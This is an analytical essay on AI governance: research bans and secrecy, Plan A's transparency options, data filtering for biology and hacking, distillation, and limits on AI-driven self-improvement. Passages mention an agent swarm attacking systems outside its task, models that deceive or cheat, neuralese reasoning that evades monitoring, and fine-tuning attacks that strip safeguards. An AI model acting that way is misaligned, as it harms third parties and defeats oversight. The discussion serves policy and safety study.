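One objection is that governments will disagree about which research is dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown with public research. In one of Plan A's imagined episodes, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI system learn on the job from small amounts of data. Governments then have to decide whether to allow the research, but according to the critique, Plan A contains no procedure for settling such disputes.

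Under the MIRI draft, the head of its technical body could restrict a new line of research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The restriction would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it, so a deadlock would leave the research legal. A deadlock over the list of approved techniques would have the opposite effect, because either country could veto an addition and keep the new method out of larger training runs. That might be enough for continual learning if the method needed a lot of compute, but the list would not help if it worked on 16 chips.

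Safety research makes it harder to decide what to restrict. The AI Futures Project thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment (giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) without also making some algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations and other activities that its technical body considers safe. But the halt is meant to give people time to solve alignment, and that may well require new ways of training models, which the draft restricts.

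Enforcement is the next difficulty. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. Monitoring researchers at the leading AI companies looks manageable, since there are roughly 5,000 of them, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have some technical knowledge of the field.

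A large secret programme would have to recruit from the small group of top researchers, and somebody would probably notice if well-known researchers disappeared. Barnett thinks researchers could get around this by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate, and governments could do so by hiding AI programmes behind military secrecy. Even a government with no such programme might struggle to prove it, because it would not want foreign inspectors in its classified laboratories.

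A few people with ordinary computers are much harder to catch, and Scher and colleagues concede that research into a new paradigm might need nothing more. This is a serious weakness in a ban, because an efficient new paradigm is also the danger that chip controls can't address. The best reply is that a ban would still slow such work, even if it didn't catch everyone doing it. Most researchers want a legal job, and they build on each other's published results. If journals, universities and investors stopped supporting a field, a few determined people might continue, but without everyone else's help. This reply is stronger if Byrnes is right that progress depends on people publishing their experiments.

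The historical evidence on restricting research is mixed. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company. Officials have enforced this "born secret" rule for decades, though the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. They might have done so in 1979, in a case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. The United States also regulated cryptography exports as weapons exports until 1996, though its attempt to restrict RSA had failed.

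Scher and colleagues cite these cases to show that governments can impose such rules, but caution that precedent doesn't prove the rules will work. The nuclear case is less encouraging than it looks, because somebody who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. An algorithm that runs on ordinary hardware has no such second barrier, so it is more like cryptography.

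### Free speech and government secrecy

A ban on publishing and teaching restricts speech. One of Plan A's designers objects that it would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and companies' arguments that their models are safe. He is still open to the idea if governments have the political will and can reduce the harm.

A supporter of restrictions replied that this objection depends on companies continuing to release new models. If governments banned them, the public would have far fewer safety claims to assess. That is fair, but somebody must eventually decide whether to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research is a strong field with a long record of success. Outsiders would struggle to check that record if much of the work were secret.

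They also address the broader fear that tracking researchers and monitoring computers would help authoritarian governments. They accept that officials could misuse these powers and propose narrow mandates and transparency to limit this. Their main defence is that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. How convincing this is depends on how likely one thinks superintelligence is without the agreement. Someone who considers it remote would be accepting surveillance to prevent a concentration of power they don't expect.

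Governments might also keep their discoveries for themselves. If the United States hid its research from foreigners, China would have a reason to spend more on its own. The supporter of restrictions therefore proposed that Chinese officials and researchers work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, with only vetted people seeing the results. But if one of these laboratories discovered an algorithm for superintelligence that needed few chips, both governments would have it, and each could run it without the other knowing.

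The agreement would survive that discovery only if both governments were too frightened of the technology to use it even in secret, which takes more conviction than signing a treaty with inspections. The supporter answered that it would still be better for two governments to have the algorithm than for everyone to have it, but put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only those two had it. On that estimate, almost all the value of secrecy comes from delaying the discovery rather than controlling it afterwards.

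### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records are of limited use if the researchers are AI systems. Barnett thinks AI able to automate AI research would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective and could drive rapid algorithmic progress without another large training run. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model therefore includes one that can substantially help develop a harmful successor.

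Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That judgement is out of date now that Claude models lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict how people use existing models as well as stop them from training new ones.

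Controlling models that have already been trained is a much larger job than controlling training. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The best open models' weights, the numbers that define a trained system, take up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted.

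Inspectors could require monitored data centres to run only approved models, or look for signs that AI systems are doing forbidden research. Neither method would detect copies of AI systems on small private clusters. But those clusters could run only a limited number of AI researchers, which would also need chips for their experiments. So controls on large data centres could still slow automated research a good deal, even if they couldn't stop it. Restricting research would then depend more on the chip limits and less on the ban on human research.

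### Plan S and what happens if it fails

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's name for a shutdown by international agreement. The project considers it a serious alternative to Plan A, and possibly a better one, but expects the agreement to break down eventually. Companies would then start racing again. If factories had kept making chips during the pause, the companies might have far more compute than they do today, and progress could be faster than if nobody had paused.

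Some supporters of a shutdown would therefore dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them. They estimate that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair a broken agreement. Scher and colleagues considered this but rejected it because they think inspectors can track chips well enough for people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

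Dismantling the industry could make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic advantage in a world full of data centres, but it might have a large one if nobody else had a data centre. It could also spend years improving its algorithms before everyone else agreed on when to restart. Supporters of dismantling reply that most of the project's chips would fail after about five years and that foreign spies would probably discover it.

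Another argument for dismantling factories is that research may be hard to control. A regulator can tell whether a lithography machine exists, but may need months to tell whether a dataset advertised as making a chatbot more pleasant has also made it smarter. One advocate of dismantling doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Halving its pace would double the times in the table, so at g = 10 the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP would take eight years instead of four.

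## Algorithms as the driver: secrecy or publication

A government that thinks algorithms drive AI progress could keep research results from its rivals or publish them, rather than ban the research. Both policies have supporters who agree that good algorithms are valuable and spread easily.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He estimated that better algorithms were making training about three times as efficient each year. American companies were making most of the algorithmic discoveries, and he thought that keeping them secret could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute. By his estimate, export controls had made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies, a disadvantage that one year of leaked algorithmic progress would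 cancel.

He also had a safety argument. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and he thought a country with a lead of one or two years could then slow down for safety work without being overtaken, but that a lead of one or two months would be too short. He complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that some talked about their work at parties in San Francisco.

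*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites Aschenbrenner's essays, also criticises security at AI developers and connects it with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. It warns that if the government built a national superintelligence project from today's supply chains, Chinese components could end up in the project's most sensitive data centres.

Since then, security researchers have mostly worked on protecting model weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for them. The highest, SL5, should plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, are working on a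 plan. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Algorithms are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to algorithms. Weights are a few very large files, but a training method exists in code, in documents and in the heads of everyone who uses it. Some of the most important methods are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call, and the 20 experts RAND consulted thought that even weak adversaries could learn secrets from people. A thief with the chips, data and engineers can use a stolen method to improve every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one working model.

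RAND's main remedy is to tell each employee only what the job requires. Its lowest two security levels are ordinary good practice, which most leading developers may already follow. The third adds formal information classification and programmes to detect disloyal employees. The top two could involve shielded facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need government help to reach them. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, and that only employees cleared for certain sensitive projects could discuss them in shared offices.

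Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods anyone should keep secret, but they warn that strong protection would make researchers less productive. That is a serious drawback for a country trying to stay ahead, though people who want AI to advance more slowly may see it as an advantage. Even temporary secrecy can be useful. RAND notes that some discoveries give their owner a lead of only a few weeks before somebody else makes them, while others might stay valuable for years.

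Aschenbrenner's safety argument also depends on the leader using its lead to be careful. *AI 2040*, the scenario that sets out Plan A, expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and doesn't expect it to slow down unilaterally. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped design the scenario, also draws a different lesson from leaks. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress and slowing one would slow the other.

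### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the designers think it would otherwise arrive.

AI systems keep improving during those years, mostly because developers use more training compute. Regulators in both countries slow algorithmic work and ban methods they consider dangerous. New discoveries become public almost immediately. The designers want most progress to come from compute, which a secret project can't copy, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas.

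Extra compute also gives developers more freedom to choose safe methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's designers, uses model reasoning as an example. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written language, which people can read. A model that reasoned in strings of internal numbers, known as "neuralese", might be more efficient but would be harder to monitor. Two countries with a verified agreement could ban neuralese and use more chips to reach the same capability. The designers call the lost efficiency a "safety tax".

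### Four options for research

Under total research transparency, which the designers recommend, almost all code, algorithms and experimental results would be public. Model weights, some of the training data and a little other sensitive information would stay inside guarded data centres, where even the researchers couldn't look at them directly. To protect the weights, the centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and the public would get a copy of everything they sent. Anyone could buy computing time there to run experiments on half-trained models. Separate data centres would run finished, approved models for ordinary users.

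Under filtered transparency, the researchers would move inside the security boundary. American and Chinese auditors would also work there and send out reports once both sides had agreed on what to redact. The researchers could still go home, and the designers expect most leaks to come through them.

A stricter option, algorithmic security, would keep researchers and auditors on site and stop them from communicating with anyone outside. This might protect the algorithms, but outsiders would learn so little that they would have to trust the auditors almost completely. The remaining option is a shutdown, essentially Plan S, which would leave few new algorithms to protect.

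The designers estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under the three options that allow research to continue. They call these figures very rough and say that they are not security experts. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds estimates for model weights and for how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world:

| Option | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety information available outside |
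|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Even total transparency doesn't leak everything, because some progress consists of things like huge datasets, which would stay in the data centres. The column for total progress assumes that half of all improvement comes from algorithms and data, and half from training compute:

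total leaked = 0.5 × algorithms leaked + 0.5 × weights leaked

For total transparency, this is 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10, or about 38 percent.

How much leaks depends heavily on what drives progress. If algorithms and data produced 80 percent of the improvement, about 56 percent of it would leak under total transparency and about 11 percent under algorithmic security. If they produced only 20 percent, the figures would be about 21 and 3 percent. Publishing research therefore gives away much less if the agreement first succeeds in shifting progress towards compute. If regulators fail to slow algorithmic work, Plan A leaks far more than its designers intend.

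### Why the designers prefer openness

Plan A accepts that publishing the research would help secret projects, but it is more concerned about bad regulation. Governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and whether to believe a company's argument that its model is safe. At present, the only experts with the latest information work for the companies, so they have a conflict of interest. If the research were public, academics, rival companies and courts could also check those arguments.

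The post's author puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with a ten-year slowdown that only caps compute, and 95 percent with a well-executed Plan A. On those figures, running a slowdown well adds more than having one at all. But they are one person's guesses, and the 95 percent assumes that governments follow the plan well. Transparency may help them do so, though they could still fail to act on what they learn.

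He is less worried about secret projects. A colleague's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and he puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement at around 20 percent, though this may be too low given how little compute Anthropic has needed. He thinks the agreement is more likely to collapse or badly deteriorate, and puts the chance of that at about 50 percent over ten years.

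Openness is also supposed to make companies less eager to race. A company that developed neuralese to gain an advantage would lose some ability to monitor its models, and would get little in return if rivals could copy the work at once. It would also know that nobody else was working on neuralese in secret, so it wouldn't need to start its own programme as a precaution.

The designers also expect other benefits. More people could do alignment research on the latest models, and smaller companies in more countries could catch up, which would make it harder for a few people to control the best AI. Companies and governments would also find it much harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to them. One critic of *AI 2040* rejects the deal as a whole but welcomes this part because he wants the public to know how companies train AI.

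But publication could weaken safety research. Companies would have less reason to pay for work that their competitors could use for free, so the plan would need large subsidies or something like temporary patents on safety techniques. Companies might also avoid tests that could embarrass them, since they couldn't keep the results private.

### Would publication slow research or speed it up?

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, the supporter of research restrictions argued that *AI 2040* has the effect of publication backwards. He said most advances in AI came from researchers publishing their ideas. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses on it. He would rather each company kept its discoveries secret.

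Publication could slow algorithmic progress by reducing the profit from a discovery, or speed it up by letting many more people build on it. It can also attract researchers who want recognition. Another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's designers, found this last point compelling when an interviewer raised it, and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

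That concession matters because without effective regulation, Plan A would be a programme for spreading better algorithms. The critics have a good historical argument, but the transformer spread when any company could buy chips and train whatever it liked. Plan A would restrict what people could legally do with a discovery. The critics' argument is strongest for methods that need little hardware.

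Other commenters pointed out that researchers might use published techniques to make existing open models dangerous, and that a government can publish a secret later but can't take a publication back. This favours caution about particular discoveries, but it doesn't settle what to do in general, because years of public scrutiny lost to secrecy can't be recovered either.

### Whether to hold back chips instead

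Under Plan A too, chips built during a pause could speed up the race after it. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, worries that the growing stock of chips could fuel a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make this happen about five times faster. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without this growth could take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

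Published algorithms add to the problem. Companies could publish a method before governments decided it was too dangerous to use. Methods banned after publication would accumulate, and a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them.

The designers would address this by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement failed, each country could destroy the other's chips, and both would fall back on smaller reserves. Davidson doubts that they would carry out the destruction, because by then AI might run much of the economy, and a government that punished a violation would have to accept enormous losses at home.

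He also worries that Plan A would help China. Under the plan, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, compared with 80 and 8 percent before the deal, and both countries would have the same published algorithms. For Aschenbrenner, this would mean giving up the lead that safety depends on. Davidson doesn't consider the objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

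Davidson leans towards the opposite order, in which governments would first stop building chip factories and adding compute, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this turned out to be unsafe, they could add chips later, whereas a government that had spent years building data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. He accepts two large drawbacks, which are that software progress leaks more easily and that it may push developers towards methods like neuralese that are harder to monitor.

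A commenter who had worked on *AI 2040* for months proposed a similar plan called "Plan A*". It keeps much of Plan A, but heavily restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms advance. He expects algorithms to improve much more slowly when researchers have few chips, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another commenter considered it one of about five plans that could compete with the published version.

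Plan A and Plan A* both start from the fact that chips are easier to control than ideas. Plan A's designers conclude that chips are the safest source of progress, while supporters of Plan A* conclude that chips are the best thing to restrict. The choice depends partly on how long an agreement would last. Extra compute makes safer methods possible if the agreement holds until 2040, but it makes the race that follows more dangerous if the agreement fails in 2033. Plan A's designers put the chance of serious trouble within ten years at about 50%, so Davidson's preference for starting with few chips looks reasonable. It would look less reasonable if algorithms turned out to improve quickly even without many chips.

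### What outsiders can learn without full publication

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports total transparency in principle. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) draws on her experience of assessing the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence, and when they could finally talk to others, considerations came up that they had missed.

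Publication would remove most of these obstacles and make rules easier to enforce, since competitors could point out violations as they happened. But Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China.

She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, and thinks it could achieve a lot, especially if the auditors work inside the companies. This resembles filtered transparency and has the same weakness. Auditors can check whether a company follows existing rules, but a small group bound by confidentiality is less likely to notice a danger nobody has thought to ask about.

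## Data as the driver: filtering, dangerous datasets and distillation

Research bans and secrecy both make the most sense if algorithmic progress consists of new methods. Much of that progress may instead come from better training data, which the standard accounting includes in algorithmic efficiency.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data produced much of the improvement credited to algorithms in the early 2020s. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's also included huge numbers of generated maths, coding and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests used to judge models. Developers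 also pay doctors and people with PhDs to write problems with worked answers. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about $1 billion each.

He admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and suggests testing the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this test. The researchers combined seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Using both gave about a 15-fold gain, much less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two figures, so the improvements partly overlap.

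The largest of these training runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than a frontier run, so the result may not hold at frontier scale. Small models have little capacity, so junk text hurts them more than it hurts large ones. Many improvements in model design also stop very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that small runs can't show.

Steven Byrnes arrives at a more even split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent small model called nanochat matches it for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might break down as follows:

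600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data)

Excluding hardware, data's share is ln 8 / ln 100, or about 45 percent. The factors are guesses he chose to fit the total, and he says he has never trained a language model. Still, it would be surprising if data had contributed little, given how much companies pay for it.

### From driver to lever

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur made an early case for using data to govern advanced AI in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024). Earlier work on data policy had mostly dealt with privacy, copyright and bias, but they asked how governments could use data to limit dangerous capabilities. They proposed measures for everyone in the supply chain. For example, developers would filter their datasets and report their contents, and data vendors would have to check who their customers were.

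Like Hooker, *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticises rules aimed only at the largest models, and it argues that governments should consider data and models together. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further and recommends that governments "govern the data before the model". China already requires developers to obtain training data lawfully, and the EU requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data used to train them. Neither rule requires developers to exclude dangerous material.

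Hausenloy and his co-authors concede that data is hard to control. Using a dataset doesn't use it up, copying it costs almost nothing, and AI models can increasingly generate more. *The Conscience Fallacy* replies that training on data at frontier scale still takes a lot of compute, which governments can find and count. That is true of frontier models but doesn't help with the small models trained on specialised data that the same paper warns about.

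### Filtering out dangerous biology

Developers can remove hazardous material from the data before training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training run, and an attacker can typically undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model that never learned the dangerous material would be harder to tamper with.

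The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist drawn from 24,453 documents about dual-use biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90 percent of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, sent them to a small classifier, which kept about half. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

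The researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology to measure knowledge related to building weapons. They did not test whether a model could help somebody build one. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on this four-option test, so they removed questions that models could guess and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no decline.

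The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing safeguards. Training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly eroded those other safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

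The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. When the researchers gave them the summary of a relevant biology paper, they answered questions about it well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the papers. They point out that someone who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model gives them limited extra help. That is less reassuring if the model can combine findings from many papers into a plan.

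Training one of these models took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, several thousand times less than a frontier run. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing biology from the remaining data. Filters also make mistakes, and internet text comes in many languages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists these among the reasons why filtering is difficult, and questions how far frontier developers can control risks at this stage.

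### Filtering out hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered the training data for a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. It wanted to keep general coding skills without releasing an open model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

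Moonshot tested the effect by having models exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

By this measure, Moonshot achieved its stated aim, since the released model is weaker at hacking than a competitor's open model and the unfiltered version would have been stronger. But filtering prevented only about a sixth of the rise (9.5 of 57 points).

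One reason may be that filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. A deeper problem is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and work through long tasks with software tools already has much of what it needs to attack a system. Dangerous facts about biological viruses are easier to remove because they appear mostly in particular documents, which a filter can find.

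### Restricting access to biological data

Filtering works only if the developer chooses to do it. Someone who wants a dangerous model can leave the material in, or train an open model on it later. Governments and research institutions could make this harder by restricting access to the data.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into tiers modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest tiers would cover the small part most likely to help an AI model learn how to make a virus more dangerous, and vetted researchers could still use that data.

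A mild form of controlled access already exists, since the dual-use biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues used for their blocklist and their attack are available only to researchers who apply for them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that companies that keep their model weights private could offer two levels of access, by training a model on filtered data and connecting it to a database of the missing knowledge only when a trusted user needs it. This would work because a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when someone supplies it, which is otherwise the main weakness of filtering.

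Restricting biological data looks more promising than restricting data in general. A language model can generate new maths problems, but determining how a mutation changes a virus requires either doing the experiment or already having data from similar ones. Such experiments require laboratories and money, so relatively few institutions would need to follow the rules. Access controls would also cover specialised biology models too small to reach any compute threshold.

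The restrictions would do much less about data that is already public, because nobody can recall every copy. They therefore have to begin before publication, when it may not be obvious which results are dangerous. They would also slow some researchers working on vaccines and treatments, who need much of the same data.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it difficult questions and keeps the best answers as training data. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of chips because they can use one expensive answer many times. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

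In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, and called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. The agencies say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

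China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Several American developers have also built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But the owners of those models chose to release them, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

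The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. These positions are closer than they sound, since the main factor can still be one of several. The best test would be to train a Chinese model with and without answers from American models, but only its developer could easily do that.

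The public evidence doesn't settle how much distillation contributes to a model's capabilities. A few billion tokens is tiny compared with the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used for one small model, but well-chosen examples late in training can have a large effect. Distillation may also leave gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI, found K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Distillation could explain the gap if the American models had refused to demonstrate hacking, but Moonshot could also have trained K3 less on it.

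Even if the US government is right, stopping unauthorised distillation would slow the companies that are catching up but not the leaders. It would make chip export controls more effective, because distillation lets Chinese developers do more with fewer chips. It would not stop companies from distilling their own models, which Byrnes thinks is the main reason that running a model of a given quality gets about three times cheaper each year. It also would not stop anyone from distilling an open model on their own computers, where no company can cut off access.

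### Misuse or speed

Someone who believes that data drives AI progress might hope to slow the whole field by restricting data. Filtering out hazardous data won't have that effect, which is partly why developers accept it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose training data was filtered this way, scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Restrictions on biological data would also leave most AI research unaffected.

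To slow AI in general, governments would have to restrict the data that makes models better at everything, such as expert-written problems and the simulated websites where models practise tasks. Hardly any of this material is dangerous in itself, so a regulator would have little basis for deciding what to ban. Governments could limit the big data vendors, which are easy to find, but AI companies could then hire the experts themselves or have their models generate more of the data.

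It is uncertain how well that last option works. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did not test generated data, and most of the datasets it compared were selected from the same stock of web pages, where better selection can only help so much. If generated data is a poor substitute, progress may slow without any new rules, and limits on expert data would have more effect. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that AI systems could do much of the work of improving datasets by training models on different versions and comparing the results. Data progress might then speed up as AI takes over more research. Those trials would still need chips, so even a government convinced that data matters most might find it easier to slow progress by limiting compute.

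## AI research done by AI as the driver: speed limits and caps on research compute

If AI systems take over more of the work of improving data and algorithms, governments may need to regulate that work directly. This view became prominent in autumn 2026. Its proponents accept that chips, methods and data all matter, but they think AI's own contribution to research increasingly determines how fast AI advances. They want to limit how fast AI can build better AI, a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

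The best-known statement of this view is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

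Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so there is a lot to study. He believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### Why rules on training runs miss the loop

Suppose a company needs six months to develop a new model, and each model makes the company's research 1.5 times faster. The next model takes four months, the one after that 2.7 months, and the one after that 1.8. These intervals shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 18 months, however many models the company builds, so in theory it would make unlimited progress within that time.

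In practice, the need for chips and time to run experiments would slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Improvements could also get harder to find. If each model made research 1.5 times faster but the next improvement were 1.5 times harder to find, every model would take six months. Even without runaway acceleration, though, a few unusually short intervals between models could leave safety researchers far behind.

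A compute threshold applies to one training run at a time. Most of the research behind that run happens earlier, in many smaller experiments that can each stay below the threshold. Rules that apply when a company releases a model can also come too late, because the company can use the model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends.

Limiting what models can do has a similar gap. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company forbidden to train a stronger model would keep discovering better algorithms. It could use them all at once when the limit ended, or somebody could steal them first. He therefore wants to restrict AI research itself.

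### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for a federal law. The outline's most novel part is a waiting period before a new model may help improve the next one.

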